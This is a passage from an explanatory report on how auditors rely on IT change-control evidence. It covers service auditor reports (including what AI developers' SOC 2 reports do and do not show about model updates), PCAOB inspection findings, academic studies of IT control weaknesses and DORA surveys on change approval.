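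The auditor may not mention the service auditor's report in the opinion on ICFR. The PCAOB explains its parallel rule for financial statements by noting that the two auditors cannot divide responsibility for the customer's statements, because the service auditor hasn't examined any part of them. If the manufacturer's auditor relies on a poor report, that auditor is responsible for the mistake.

Some auditors have skipped these steps. The Center for Audit Quality (2017), an American group that represents accounting firms, warned auditors of securities brokers about two common failings. Some had no evidence about necessary controls at the provider's subcontractors, and some did not address the gap between the report's period and the year under audit.

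### A clean report that doesn't cover the change

A provider can leave its subcontractors' controls out of the report, which auditors call the carve-out method, or include them, which they call the inclusive method. ContinuumCloud carved out Amazon Web Services, which hosts its software. The report lists no ContinuumCloud controls under the physical security objective and refers the reader to Amazon's. A-LIGN's opinion therefore depends on Amazon's controls having worked, and A-LIGN did not test them.

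The carved-out party can be part of the same company. PwC gave Paychex a clean opinion on its payroll processing for October 2021 to September 2022, but Paychex treated its own IT department as a subservice organization, the standard term for such a subcontractor, and covered it in a separate SOC 1 report. That report covered application, database and operating system changes, while the payroll report covered the yearly updates to tax withholding tables, which a second person had to check before release. A customer's auditor who obtained only the payroll report would have evidence about changes to the tax tables but almost none about changes to the program that uses them. Paychex warns on the cover that the two reports belong together.

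Paychex also left the setup of new clients out of scope. Customers who ran one of its programs on their own computers were responsible for installing the latest version promptly, so part of the change control depended on them.

Now suppose the manufacturer's payroll provider has a clean Type 2 report for January to September. The report carves out a subcontractor that writes the tax module. Four changes affect the manufacturer's payroll during the year:

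| Change | Does the report cover it? | Where else the auditor can look |
|---|---|---|
| May: the provider updates its payroll program | Yes, as part of the population tested | The manufacturer's own checks after the update |
| Late June: the manufacturer edits its overtime rule | No | The approval for the edit, and a recalculation of some wages |
| August: the subcontractor releases a new tax module | Only the provider's handling of the installation | The subcontractor's own report, and a recalculation of some taxes |
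| November: the provider updates its program again | No, because the period has ended | Questions to the provider, and a recalculation of some wages |

The June change goes wrong. While adding a new shift, the payroll manager enters 45 hours instead of 40 as the point at which overtime begins. The mistake affects 200 workers, who each work 44 hours a week at $30 an hour and should get an extra $15 for each hour over 40. The provider's program applies the rule it was given and pays them no overtime premium. From July 1 to the end of the year, the manufacturer underpays them by

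200 workers × 4 hours × $15 × 26 weeks = $312,000

The manufacturer's wage expense and its debts to employees are too low by that amount. Nobody at the provider made a mistake, and the service auditor had no reason to report one. The manufacturer's auditor could find the error by recalculating one affected worker's pay with the overtime rule from the employment contract. A recalculation that used the 45 hours in the payroll system would produce the same wrong figure.

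### What AI providers' reports cover

If the manufacturer uses an AI model to read quantities and prices from supplier invoices, it depends on the model's developer much as it depends on the payroll company. The developer can replace the model, and the manufacturer's auditor cannot inspect how the developer did so.

AI developers mainly offer SOC 2 reports. A SOC 1 report covers controls that matter to customers' financial reporting, while a SOC 2 report covers whichever of five categories the provider chooses: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Processing integrity, which concerns whether a system processes data completely and accurately, is closest to the manufacturer's concern.

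OpenAI's *Security & privacy* page lists a SOC 2 Type 2 report that covers every category except processing integrity. According to OpenAI's *Trust Portal*, the latest report covers July 2025 to June 2026 and is available only to logged-in users. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) lists the products in scope, such as ChatGPT Enterprise and the API Platform through which other companies' software uses OpenAI's models, but it lists no model versions. Anthropic lists SOC 2 Type I and Type II reports for its commercial products and supplies its compliance documents on request. Neither company lists a SOC 1 report.

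These examinations still cover change control. One of the AICPA's security criteria concerns authorizing, testing and approving changes to infrastructure, data, software and procedures. A customer with access to the report can see which controls the developer described and how the service auditor tested them. The tests might cover the release of new model weights or only the code around the model, but in either case they would not show that a new model reads invoices as well as the old one.

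OpenAI and Anthropic also hold certificates under the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, which the Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) describes as a standard for establishing, maintaining and continually improving an AI management system. When Anthropic (2025) announced its certificate, it pointed to its policies and processes for designing, developing and deploying AI systems. OpenAI says its AI management system covers both products and models, so this certificate is more relevant to model changes than a SOC 2 report on security. But a certificate states that an organization's management system meets the standard, without listing a sample of model updates and the test results for each. Outside assessors working inside AI companies might be able to examine such a sample.

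METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has a public SOC 2 report on a platform it runs itself. The *2025 SOC 2 Type 1 Report* (2025) covers only the design of security controls on August 1, 2025, so it provides no evidence that they worked over time.

Customers of AI developers therefore need their own controls. AlertMedia, which sells emergency communication software, stated in June 2026 that its staff review each new model from its cloud provider for security, privacy, legal and compliance risks before deciding whether to adopt it. The manufacturer could also test accuracy by running 200 old invoices with known contents through each new model before using it. If the model reads all 200 correctly, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on its error rate for similar invoices is about 1.5 percent, or 150 misread invoices in 10,000.

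This control works only if the manufacturer knows when the model changes. If the developer can change the system behind the same product name without telling customers, the manufacturer would have to run the test on a schedule, perhaps every week, and could still process several days of invoices before noticing a problem.

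## What inspectors find when they check auditors' tests of IT controls

If an auditor tests a sample of changes carelessly, or relies on a provider's report without reading the exceptions, shareholders will probably never know. The PCAOB checks some of this work for companies listed in the United States. Its inspectors read the auditor's file on a finished audit and judge whether the evidence supports the opinion.

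### How an inspection works

Every year, the PCAOB inspects firms that regularly audit more than 100 listed companies. It generally inspects smaller firms at least once every three years. The PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Procedures* sets out the steps. Inspectors choose the audits without the firm's input. They read the work papers for selected areas of each audit, such as revenue or inventory, and interview the people who did the work. If they think something is missing, they discuss it with the firm and may then send a written comment form, to which the firm can reply. The PCAOB then decides whether to include the finding in its report.

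The most serious findings go into Part I.A of the report. They mean the PCAOB believes the firm signed its opinion on the financial statements, on ICFR or on both without enough evidence. The accounts may still have been right. Inspectors see only what the auditor kept and what the company published, without direct access to the company's managers or books. If the manufacturer's auditor never tested the release procedure, inspectors could learn that from the file, but they could not enter a faulty invoice to see whether the match stops it.

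Inspectors choose most audits for review because of their risks. In 2025 they reviewed 312 audits by the six largest firms, of which 234 were chosen for risk, 59 at random, and 19 by a special team studying particular topics. Of the 39 audits that ended up in Part I.A, 36 came from the risk-based group. That is 15 percent of the group, compared with 4 percent of the remaining audits, so the overall rate probably overstates how often an ordinary audit by these firms falls short. The gap varies from year to year. The PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025) gives expected Part I.A rates of 37 percent for risk-based selections and 19 percent for random ones in 2024, but 40 and 39 percent for 2023.

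### System reports taken on trust

In December 2012 the PCAOB published its first full review of how eight large firms were applying Auditing Standard No. 5. According to Accounting Today's *PCAOB Finds Problems with Audits of Internal Controls*, inspectors found too little evidence for the opinion on internal control over financial reporting (ICFR) in 46 of 309 audits, or 15 percent, and 32 of the 46 had two or more deficiencies. Investment Executive reported that in 85 percent of the 46, the firm also had too little evidence for its opinion on the financial statements. This overlap is to be expected because auditors who rely on controls do less direct checking.

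The 15 percent covers controls of every kind. The PCAOB's staff addressed IT more specifically the next year, in Staff Audit Practice Alert No. 11. Accounting Today's *PCAOB Warns of Deficiencies in Internal Control Audits* lists IT considerations among the alert's topics, including system-generated data and reports. *CFO* noted that auditors often did too little to test the controls over such reports, and often gathered too little evidence to extend an interim test to year-end.

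A manager reviewing a report can't notice entries the program left out, so the auditor has to either test the report directly or test the program once and then rely on the general controls over it.

Both faults were still common more than ten years later. In one example from 2024, PCAOB staff described an audit team that had not tested the controls over certain reports "as they relied on information that originated from the system." In another, a team tested controls at an interim date and did no further work before year-end, not even asking whether anything had changed.

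### Three cases out of 39

In August 2026 the PCAOB published its reports on the 2025 inspections of the six largest firms. The inspections mostly covered audits of 2024 accounts. The PCAOB expressly tied deficiencies to ITGCs in three of the 39 audits in Part I.A of the reports.

Only one of the three concerns change control. The PCAOB's *2025 Inspection KPMG LLP* (2026) describes an industrial company that used an IT system to process transactions in long-lived assets, such as buildings and machines. KPMG's auditors selected a control under which the company tested and approved system changes before putting them into production, but they did not evaluate what the person responsible did to check that each change had been properly tested and approved. They had also tested an automated control over purchases, and this control used data from the same system. The PCAOB concluded that the test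 of the automated control was inadequate because the test of the general control was inadequate.

The manufacturer's auditor would make the same mistake by collecting 25 signed approvals without asking what the release manager reviewed before signing. The finding also shows that the PCAOB reasons from general controls to application controls in practice.

In the other two cases, the company had already reported that its ITGCs were ineffective, and the auditor used data from the affected systems without checking it enough.

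- **Grant Thornton.** The client's revenue process was highly automated, and the client had reported a material weakness in the ITGCs over the systems involved. The auditors used reports from those systems to test deductions from revenue. The PCAOB (2026) found that their approach to checking the reports depended on the same ITGCs that had failed. For the main type of revenue, the auditors had entered transactions of their own but had not tested any that regular customers initiated.
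- **BDO.** A communications company recorded some of its revenue from data on customer activity. It had reported material weaknesses in the ITGCs over the systems that processed the data. According to the PCAOB (2026), BDO's auditors did not do enough to test whether the data was accurate.

The Grant Thornton case shows that test transactions are not enough when ITGCs are ineffective. The manufacturer's auditor would also have to check some of the invoices that suppliers actually sent during the year.

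Inspectors found problems involving automated controls or calculations in four more of the 39 audits, but did not mention ITGCs. In one, KPMG's auditors tested data that a client's automated controls had uploaded and extracted, but did not test how the controls were configured or programmed. Grant Thornton's auditors tested an automated calculation of revenue, but did not test any controls over the contract dates that staff typed into it. The PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026) describes nearly the same omission in the audit of a financial company. At another financial company, BDO's auditors selected a control that included a review of the logic behind automated loan calculations, but did not test that review.

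In another KPMG case, the auditors tested a control over certain customer assets after year-end but did nothing to establish that it had not changed since year-end. This is the roll-forward problem in reverse, because a test in January is evidence about December 31 only if the control was the same on both dates.

The three cases in 312 audits do not show how often auditors test ITGCs properly, because inspectors review only parts of each audit and the PCAOB does not publish how often those parts include ITGCs. Its categories are also broad. One of them, insufficient testing of data or reports that the auditor relied on, can involve ITGCs and appears in at least 12 of the 39 audits, including the Grant Thornton and BDO cases above.

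### Better audits or a gentler regulator

The number of audits in Part I.A has fallen quickly. Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, give these figures by year of inspection:

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 12 of 56 (21%) | 9 of 63 (14%) | 3 of 64 (5%) |
| EY | 22 of 59 (37%) | 18 of 64 (28%) | 3 of 64 (5%) |
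| KPMG | 15 of 58 (26%) | 13 of 64 (20%) | 8 of 64 (13%) |
| PwC | 10 of 57 (18%) | 10 of 64 (16%) | 6 of 64 (9%) |
| Big Four together | 59 of 230 (26%) | 50 of 255 (20%) | 20 of 256 (8%) |
| BDO | 25 of 29 (86%) | 18 of 30 (60%) | 10 of 29 (34%) |
| Grant Thornton | 15 of 28 (54%) | 13 of 27 (48%) | 9 of 27 (33%) |

Findings about control testing fell even faster. In Part I.A of the six reports, the PCAOB cited its standard on ICFR audits 192 times for 2023, 159 times for 2024 and 48 times for 2025. EY's citations fell from 54 to 4 between 2024 and 2025, which accounts for much of that year's drop. EY's revenue deficiencies in 2023 and 2024 included its testing of controls over IT systems (PCAOB, 2026), but it had no such finding in 2025.

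EY attributes the improvement to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. PCAOB staff attributed the previous year's smaller improvement to more on-site work, better training, closer supervision and stronger national offices. These explanations are plausible, but nobody has published measurements of how much each factor contributed.

George Kramer, a lawyer who spent 12 years in the PCAOB's general counsel's office, doubts that better auditing explains the whole fall. His article on a Columbia Law School site, the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026), makes several arguments:

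- The trend since 2022 pointed to a Big Four rate of about 17 percent for 2025, or 14 percent if one leaves out 2022. The actual rate was 8 percent.
- The odds that chance alone produced the Big Four's improvement from 2024 to 2025 were about 1 in 14,000.
- The SEC, which oversees the PCAOB, had replaced all but one of its board members, cut its budget and required it to reduce its staff.
- The reports on KPMG and Deloitte carry the date May 21, 2026, but PwC's is dated June 12 and EY's July 22. A year earlier, all four had the same date. Kramer suspects that some firms persuaded the board, or less probably the SEC, to remove findings.

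The odds calculation makes luck an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't show whether audits got better or inspections became more lenient. It also assumes the audits are comparable from year to year, although inspectors choose most of them for their risks and the PCAOB warns that the mix changes. The dates are suggestive, but a difficult technical question could also delay a report. Kramer thinks this is unlikely, but concedes that any answer must be speculative because the law keeps the PCAOB's deliberations secret.

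Better auditing probably explains part of the fall. Ho and Flook write that preliminary findings had already indicated an improvement in 2025, before the new chair and two other new members joined the board in February 2026. The combined rate for BDO and Grant Thornton, which have less political influence than the Big Four, also fell, from 54 to 34 percent, though this was a smaller proportional drop than the Big Four's. The public record does not show how much of the fall is due to better auditing. Comparing the draft reports with the published ones would help, and Kramer points out that companies' audit committees can ask their auditors for the drafts.

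If the board did remove findings, the three ITGC cases from 2025 may be an undercount. A longer comparison suggests some real progress. In 2025 the PCAOB reported deficiencies in the ICFR part of 24 of the 268 combined audits it reviewed at the six firms, or 9 percent, compared with 15 percent at eight firms in 2010. But the rate did not fall steadily between those years, and the two groups of audits are not strictly comparable.

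Future reports may contain fewer such cases. According to Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*, the new board plans to examine each firm's overall system of quality control instead of deficiencies in specific audits. The PCAOB would then judge audit firms much as auditors judge software, by the process that produces the work. Inspectors would still need to examine some audits to know whether a well-designed system produces good ones. The public might also learn less, because the PCAOB can't publish criticisms of a firm's quality control if the firm fixes the problems to the board's satisfaction within 12 months.

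### One restatement in 312 audits

The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) stresses that inspection findings rarely lead to restatements. Only one of the 312 audits reviewed in 2025 resulted in a restatement. The company, a health care client of BDO, had miscalculated losses on businesses it planned to sell. The PCAOB's account of the error does not mention software.

A second company in Part I.A, a PwC client, restated its accounts because it had classified convertible debt incorrectly. The PCAOB (2026) describes that restatement as unrelated to its review. The Center's figure is therefore right for restatements that inspections prompted, but auditors had missed material errors at 2 of the 39 companies.

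The low number of restatements is less reassuring about the accounts than it seems, because a restatement requires someone to find the error, and inspectors have no access to the company's systems. None of the three ITGC cases led to a reported restatement. At KPMG's industrial client, the approvals may have been careful and the software correct, or a faulty change may have gone through unnoticed. The inspectors established only that KPMG's auditors had not done enough to know which. At the other two companies, management had already admitted that the ITGCs were ineffective, but the revenue figures could still have been right.

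## Statistical studies and experiments on IT control weaknesses

Inspectors can find that an auditor tested too little, but they cannot determine how often a weak general control leads to errors in a company's accounts. Researchers have looked for that link by comparing published data on companies that did and did not disclose IT weaknesses. They have also run experiments in which auditors plan their work for a fictional client with risky IT.

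### Which IT weaknesses companies disclose

Hermanson, Ivancevich and Ivancevich (2007), in *IT-Related Material Weaknesses In Internal Control*, read the reports of 109 companies that had disclosed such weaknesses, mostly for 2004, the first year of auditors' reports under Section 404. The companies had 254 IT weaknesses between them:

| Type | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Access controls | 72 | 28% |
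| Change management | 32 | 13% |
| Documentation | 18 | 7% |
| Spreadsheet controls | 16 | 6% |
| Disaster recovery plan | 15 | 6% |
| Segregation of duties | 15 | 6% |
| Application controls | 7 | 3% |
| Other | 79 | 31% |

Access weaknesses were more than twice as common as change management weaknesses, but the ratio is rough. The researchers put each weakness into a single category, so poor documentation of change procedures could count as a documentation problem, and uncontrolled edits to a spreadsheet as a spreadsheet problem. Access weaknesses may also be easier to find. An auditor can see from one list that a programmer has too many access rights, but has to check a sample of changes to learn that staff skipped the tests.

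Most of the change management disclosures were vague. Those with more detail usually mentioned the authorization and testing of changes.

IT weaknesses make up a much larger share of disclosures now than they did at first. *The Disclosure of Material Weaknesses in Internal Control after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (Ge and McVay, 2005) covers 493 weaknesses from the two years before auditors had to report on controls, and only 14 of them (3 percent) concerned technology. Deloitte reports that 61 percent of companies disclosing material weaknesses in a recent 12-month period had at least one involving technology, and that weaknesses related to ITGCs have increased significantly every year since 2021. The two percentages are not directly comparable because the first counts weaknesses and the second counts companies, but the difference is too large for the method of counting to explain all of it.

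A rise in disclosed ITGC weaknesses doesn't mean companies' IT controls got worse, because companies now run more of their accounting through software and auditors test ITGCs more thoroughly than they did in 2003. The number of disclosures also depends on which companies are listed. Moss Adams' *Trends in Public Company Material Weaknesses* (2025) puts the share of companies reporting ineffective controls in 2021 at over 26 percent, and links that spike to a boom in companies that went public by merging with a listed shell.

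Newer disclosures separate change control from other IT controls no more clearly than older ones. According to Appel (2023), the software company Qualtrics reported a material weakness for 2022 and described it as a single problem with its assessment of ITGC risks, covering access, change management and the information used in other controls. A researcher could code this as an access weakness, a change weakness or neither. KPMG (2025) reviewed 1,134 reports from 2020 to 2024 and also notes that weaknesses often resulted from several overlapping issues.

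### Misstated accounts and missed forecasts

Klamm and Watson (2009), in *SOX 404 Reported Internal Control Weaknesses*, studied 490 companies that reported material weaknesses in the first year of Section 404. They sorted the weaknesses by whether they involved IT and by the five components, such as risk assessment and monitoring, of a widely used internal control framework. Companies with IT-related weak components reported more material weaknesses and more misstatements than the others.

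All 490 companies had at least one material weakness, so the comparison is not simply between companies with good and bad controls. But part of the result could arise because a company with more weaknesses is more likely to have one that involves IT. If each weakness independently had a 20 percent chance of involving IT, a company with one weakness would have a 20 percent chance of being in the IT group, and a company with five would have a 67 percent chance (1 − 0.8⁵). The IT group would then have more weaknesses on average, and probably more misstatements, even if IT weaknesses did no more harm than others.

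The pattern was also strongest in the general management of IT, meaning the control environment, risk assessment and monitoring. Change approval and testing belong mainly to another component, control activities. The result is therefore better evidence about companies that manage IT badly overall than about companies that skip tests before a release.

Li, Peters and colleagues (2010), in *The Consequences of Information Technology Control Weaknesses on Management Information Systems*, used a different outcome, the accuracy of managers' own profit forecasts. (A later version appeared in a journal in 2012.) Managers base their forecasts partly on figures from the accounting system, so bad data should lead to bad forecasts. The researchers measured each error as the gap between forecast and actual earnings per share, divided by the share price. Their sample covered 2004 to 2006:

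| | No material weakness | Non-IT weakness | IT weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company-years | 2,708 | 277 | 40 |
| Average forecast error, as a share of the stock price | 0.9% | 1.6% | 4.1% |
| The same error on a $20 share | $0.18 | $0.32 | $0.82 |
| Company made a loss | 8% | 20% | 38% |
| Audited by a Big Four firm | 93% | 91% | 55% |

The companies with IT weaknesses also lost money more often, were smaller, and had less steady cash flows, all of which make profits harder to predict. After adjusting for these and several other differences, Li and colleagues still found that an IT weakness added 2.5 percent of the share price to the forecast error, or 50 cents on a $20 share. A non-IT weakness added 0.4 percent, or 8 cents.

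They also compared each company with itself from one year to the next, which removes the effect of any constant differences between companies. When a company reported a new IT weakness, its forecast error grew by 3.1 percent of the share price. When a company no longer reported one, its error shrank by 0.7 percent, which narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.058). This is better evidence than the comparison between companies, though the researchers acknowledge that the groups whose status changed were quite small.

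In their last test, they divided the IT weaknesses into three kinds and put change management under "data processing integrity," together with program development, maintenance and the company's general framework for IT controls. This kind had the strongest link with forecast errors, and access and security weaknesses had a weaker one. Weaknesses in the structure and use of systems were associated with *smaller* errors once the other two kinds were taken into account.

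A badly structured system probably does not improve forecasts. The result more likely arose because 40 company-years are too few to divide three ways, especially if many companies had more than one kind of weakness. The result for data processing integrity comes from the same 40 company-years, so it is weak support for any claim about change control.

IT weaknesses may also make other problems last longer. In *Determinants of the Persistence of Internal Control Weaknesses* (2012), Klamm, Kobelsky and Watson examined how much a company's reported weaknesses affect what it reports in later years. According to North Dakota State University, where Klamm taught, they separated company-wide IT weaknesses from other company-wide weaknesses and from problems with single accounts. Companies with IT weaknesses were slower to fix their other weaknesses. The IT problems may have gotten in the way, or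 the same managers may have been slow to fix everything.

### Why disclosed weaknesses are a poor guide to causes

A company discloses a weakness only after someone has found it, and a misstatement is one of the things that make people look. Auditing standards also treat a material misstatement as an indicator of a material weakness. For these reasons alone, disclosed weaknesses can be associated with misstatements even if the weaknesses cause none.

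Suppose that 100 of 1,000 companies have a change control weakness that has no effect on the accounts, and that 5 percent of companies have a misstatement whether or not they have the weakness. Because people investigate misstatements, the chance that they find the weakness is 60 percent at a company that also has a misstatement and 20 percent at one that doesn't. Of the 100 companies with the weakness, 5 have a misstatement and 3 of those disclose the weakness, while 19 of the other 95 disclose it.

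| | Companies | With a misstatement | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakness disclosed | 22 | 3 | 13.6% |
| No weakness disclosed | 978 | 47 | 4.8% |

A researcher with these data would report that companies with the weakness are almost three times as likely to misstate their accounts.

The timing of companies' disclosures suggests that late discovery of control weaknesses is a serious problem. Calvin (2017), in *Material Weakness Discovery Lag and Misstatement Risk*, analyzed 8,648 company-years from 2004 to 2013, covering weaknesses of every kind. Companies that disclosed new weaknesses one year were more likely to have misstated their accounts the year before, which implies that the weaknesses already existed then. In a smaller sample of companies that later corrected their accounts, weaknesses disclosed in the year of the misstatement concerned the same financial area as the misstatement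 in only about 4 percent of cases, compared with 15 to 23 percent for new weaknesses disclosed the following year.

Calvin's explanation is that auditors who find one weakness often lack the time to look for others until the next audit. A simpler explanation for some of the later disclosures may be that the company discovered the misstatement and traced it to the control. Either way, the year of disclosure is a poor guide to when a control stopped working.

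Late discovery can also hide a real effect. If most weaknesses go undisclosed at first, many companies with weak controls are counted as having effective ones, which makes the two groups look more alike than they are. Calvin cites Rice and Weber, who found that most misstatements affected periods in which the company had disclosed no weakness. The studies could therefore overstate or understate the harm that IT weaknesses do, and the published data don't show which error is larger.

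The weakness and the bad figures could also have a common cause. Ge and McVay found that companies disclosing weaknesses were smaller, less profitable and more complex than others, and often blamed a shortage of qualified accountants. A company that can't afford good accountants probably also lacks the money for a good release manager. Hamdan (2011), in *Examining the Antecedents of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404 IT Control Weaknesses*, found fewer disclosures of IT weaknesses at companies whose IT executives had more power, more expertise and pay closer to that of other executives, and whose audit committees included people with IT experience. Directors who understand IT may prevent accounting errors in ways unrelated to change control.

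Li and colleagues' year-to-year comparison deals with part of this objection, because a company's size or industry rarely changes much in a year. They also found no significant correlation between how volatile a company was and whether its IT weaknesses came and went. But the comparison can't rule out a single event that causes both problems. If a company buys a competitor and merges the two accounting systems, its IT controls may fail and its profits may become harder to predict in the same year.

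Finally, the auditor's judgment affects which cases researchers can study, because a change control deficiency appears in a public report only if the auditor or the managers think it could let a material error through. If the manufacturer's release manager skipped reviews for a cafeteria scheduling system, nobody outside the company would hear of it. Disclosed weaknesses are therefore the ones that already looked dangerous, and their link with errors partly reflects auditors' ability to recognize danger.

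### How auditors respond to IT risk in experiments

Even a harmful weakness may leave the published accounts correct, because an auditor who knows about it can check more payments directly. Experiments can test whether auditors do this, and they leave less doubt about causes because the researcher decides what each auditor sees.

Two of the experiments involved enterprise resource planning (ERP) systems, which run purchasing, sales, accounting and other functions on one shared database. An error in one part of such a system can spread quickly to the others. Hunton, Wright and Wright, in *Are Financial Auditors Overconfident in Their Ability to Assess Risks* (2004), gave a case to financial auditors and IT audit specialists. Some participants read that the client had an ERP system and others that it had an older kind of system, but both versions contained the same planted control weakness.

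The specialists saw more danger in the ERP system, for example to database security and from interdependent processes. The financial auditors were less concerned, failed to recognize the planted weakness in either version, and were unlikely to call in a specialist for the ERP client.

Brazel and Agoglia (2007), in *An Examination of Auditor Planning Judgments*, studied how auditors plan their work when an IT specialist is already on the team. The participants were 74 audit seniors from six firms, with an average of 3.7 years of experience. Each read about a client that had moved its sales records to a new ERP system mid-year. The case mentioned possible problems with the transfer of old data and with an added package of controls. An IT specialist had tested the new system's controls and concluded that they appeared reliable.

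The researchers varied only the description of the specialist. About half of the auditors read about a specialist with four years of experience, training in the client's system and a record of very effective tests. The rest read about one with eight months of experience, no such training and a weaker record. After the case, the participants rated their own expertise in complex accounting systems, and the researchers split them into two groups at the median rating, excluding three who fell exactly on it.

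All participants also had last year's audit plan, which put the risk of a control failure at 40 percent and called for 12 procedures and 93 hours of direct checking. Their average plans for the current year were as follows:

| Specialist | Auditor's own IT expertise | Control risk | Procedures | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | High | 66% | 13.5 | 115 |
| Weak | Low | 53% | 11.8 | 99 |
| Strong | High | 54% | 12.2 | 96 |
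| Strong | Low | 39% | 12.2 | 104 |

The second row is worrying because the auditors noticed that the specialist was weak and rated the control risk well above last year's 40 percent, yet they planned slightly fewer procedures than last year and added only about six hours. The auditors with more IT expertise added procedures and 22 hours, and assigned more of the work to senior staff. Six experienced auditors who did not take part in the main experiment rated the plans. The gap in quality between the high- and low-expertise auditors' plans was about four times as large when the specialist was weak.

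Brazel and Agoglia suggest that the less expert auditors knew something might be wrong but not what to do about it, so they relied on last year's plan. When the specialist was weak, these auditors listed an average of 2.2 risks from the new system, compared with 4.8 for the more expert group. The number of risks auditors listed partly explained the number of procedures they planned.

The statistical evidence is modest. Two of the differences in the effect of expertise only just reached or narrowly missed the 5 percent threshold, and the researchers used one-sided tests, which are easier to pass. Each combination of specialist description and auditor expertise had only 15 to 20 people. The researchers randomly assigned the description of the specialist but not the auditors' expertise, and auditors who seek out IT work may differ in other ways. The seniors also spent about half an hour on the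 case and, unlike on a real audit, couldn't ask a manager for help.

Still, the result fits other evidence that auditors recognize risks more easily than they change their plans. Calvin cites an experiment by Mauldin and Wolfe (2014) in which a significant minority of auditors made the wrong adjustments to their direct tests after learning of a material weakness. If the manufacturer's auditor learned that developers had skipped testing for three months, writing "high risk" in the file would not uncover the wrong payments. The auditor would also have to work out that orders delivered in two parts were the likely problem, and check those.

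Both ERP cases involve a whole new system. Replacing a sales system gives the auditor an obvious reason for concern, but 26 small releases a year may not. The experiments therefore don't show how auditors respond to failures in routine change control, which they might handle worse.

### What a study of change control would need

None of these studies re-tested an application control. They measured misstatements, forecast errors and audit plans, which are only indirect evidence of whether the match tested in February still works in December. Researchers would have to study that question inside companies or audit firms, where the records include change control deficiencies too minor to publish.

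Researchers could pick companies with sound controls over access and operations, so that they differed mainly in how they managed changes. They would record how many sampled changes lacked approval or tests, then directly re-test each company's automated controls at year-end, regardless of the state of its general controls. The re-testers should not know which companies had poor change control, or they might examine those companies more closely.

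Such a study would need many more cases than the existing ones had. Suppose a control has stopped working at 5 percent of companies with good change control and 10 percent with poor change control. Researchers would need about 435 companies in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. Li and colleagues had 40 company-years with IT weaknesses of any kind. Testing 30 controls at each company would help less than it seems, because all 30 go through the same release procedure and may fail together.

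Better-managed companies would probably still have better change control, so comparing companies would not rule out common causes. A large company that is introducing automatic enforcement of reviews and tests could help. If it randomly chose which divisions got the new release tool in January and which in July, researchers could compare how many controls failed in each group during the first half of the year. The divisions would share the same top management and auditor.

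A study of only the companies with good change control would still be useful, because auditors now decide by judgment how long to rely on an old test. If researchers re-tested one old baseline at each of 300 such companies and found that all the controls still worked, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on the failure rate for similar controls would be about 1 percent.

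## Surveys and operating data on change approval

Change control is based on the assumption that a change is less likely to fail if people approve and test it before release. Software delivery researchers have tried to check this, mostly by asking companies how they handle changes and how often those changes fail. The evidence is stronger for testing than for approval.

### What set the best IT departments apart

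In the mid-2000s the IT Process Institute, a research group in Oregon, surveyed companies about their controls and performance to learn whether the controls they were adding for Sarbanes-Oxley also made their IT departments work better. According to Tenable's *Security and IT Controls*, all the high performers and none of the low performers had two controls: monitoring for unauthorized changes and defined consequences for making such changes on purpose. The first control finds changes that bypassed the procedure and the second discourages staff from bypassing it, so neither is itself an approval.

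The IT Process Institute's *IT Controls Performance Benchmark*, which used data on more than 330 organizations, found that 12 of 53 controls could predict 60 percent of the variation in performance. Picking the best predictors from a long list can produce a high figure by chance, but probably not one this high. If all 53 controls were unrelated to performance, together they would appear to explain only about 16 percent of the variation among 330 organizations (53/329). A common cause of both good controls and good performance, such as good management, is a more likely explanation than chance. Managers who report on both controls and results may also be too generous about both.

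A second study, the IT Process Institute's *Change Configuration and Release Performance Study*, covered 57 recommended practices and 15 performance measures at 341 organizations. Its first finding was "Release trumps change." Careful building, testing and rollback of releases were associated with better results on many measures, while tracking and overseeing changes did not improve performance on their own. Separation of duties and limited access to production were also associated with better performance.

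*A Checklist for Process Improvement* (Kim, 2007) recommended the same two controls that had distinguished the high performers. Kim had contributed to the institute's research and was chief technology officer of Tripwire, which Baseline described as a developer of change management software. His company stood to benefit from the finding, though the finding may still be right.

### Approval by an outside body

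Kim later worked on surveys that seem to suggest the opposite. DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), now part of Google Cloud, regularly surveys software professionals about how they build and release programs. *Accelerate* (Forsgren, Humble and Kim, 2018) used the surveys from 2014 to 2017 to compare several ways of approving changes, including approval of every production change by an outside body (such as a manager or change advisory board), approval of high-risk changes only, and review by colleagues. Octopus Deploy's *Change Advisory Boards Don't Work* quotes the book as finding that outside approval was associated with slower releases and slower recovery from failures, and "had no correlation with change fail rate."

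DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps 2019* (2019) returned to the subject with almost 1,000 respondents. They estimated what percentage of changes to their main application degraded the service and then needed a repair, such as a hotfix or a return to the previous version. Respondents whose organizations required outside approval for significant changes were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers, and DORA found no evidence that formal approval went with fewer failed changes. (One sentence in the report describes earlier research as linking heavy approval to lower failure rates. It contradicts both the book and the rest of the report, and is probably a slip.)

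The 2.6 figure is weaker evidence against approval boards than it seems, because DORA ranks performance partly by how long a finished change takes to reach production. Approval takes time, so a company with a board tends to rank lower even if the board prevents failures.

The result on failure rates is more relevant, but the measure is crude. The median answer was 0 to 15 percent for elite, high and medium performers, and 46 to 60 percent for low performers. If a board cut the manufacturer's failures from 200 to 40 of its 2,000 changes, the rate would fall from 10 to 2 percent but stay in the 0 to 15 percent band.

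The direction of cause and effect is also unclear. Octopus Deploy notes that companies sometimes create a board after a series of failed releases. Suppose companies with fragile systems would have a failure rate of 10 percent without a board and 5 percent with one, while companies with sturdier systems have a rate of 5 percent without a board. A survey taken at one point in time would find no correlation between boards and failures, even though the boards had halved the failure rate at the companies that created them.

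More than half of the 2019 respondents worked in development, engineering or DevOps roles, so many of them probably had to wait for approvals. DORA reports a 3 percent margin of error, but that applies only to a random sample, and its respondents volunteered.

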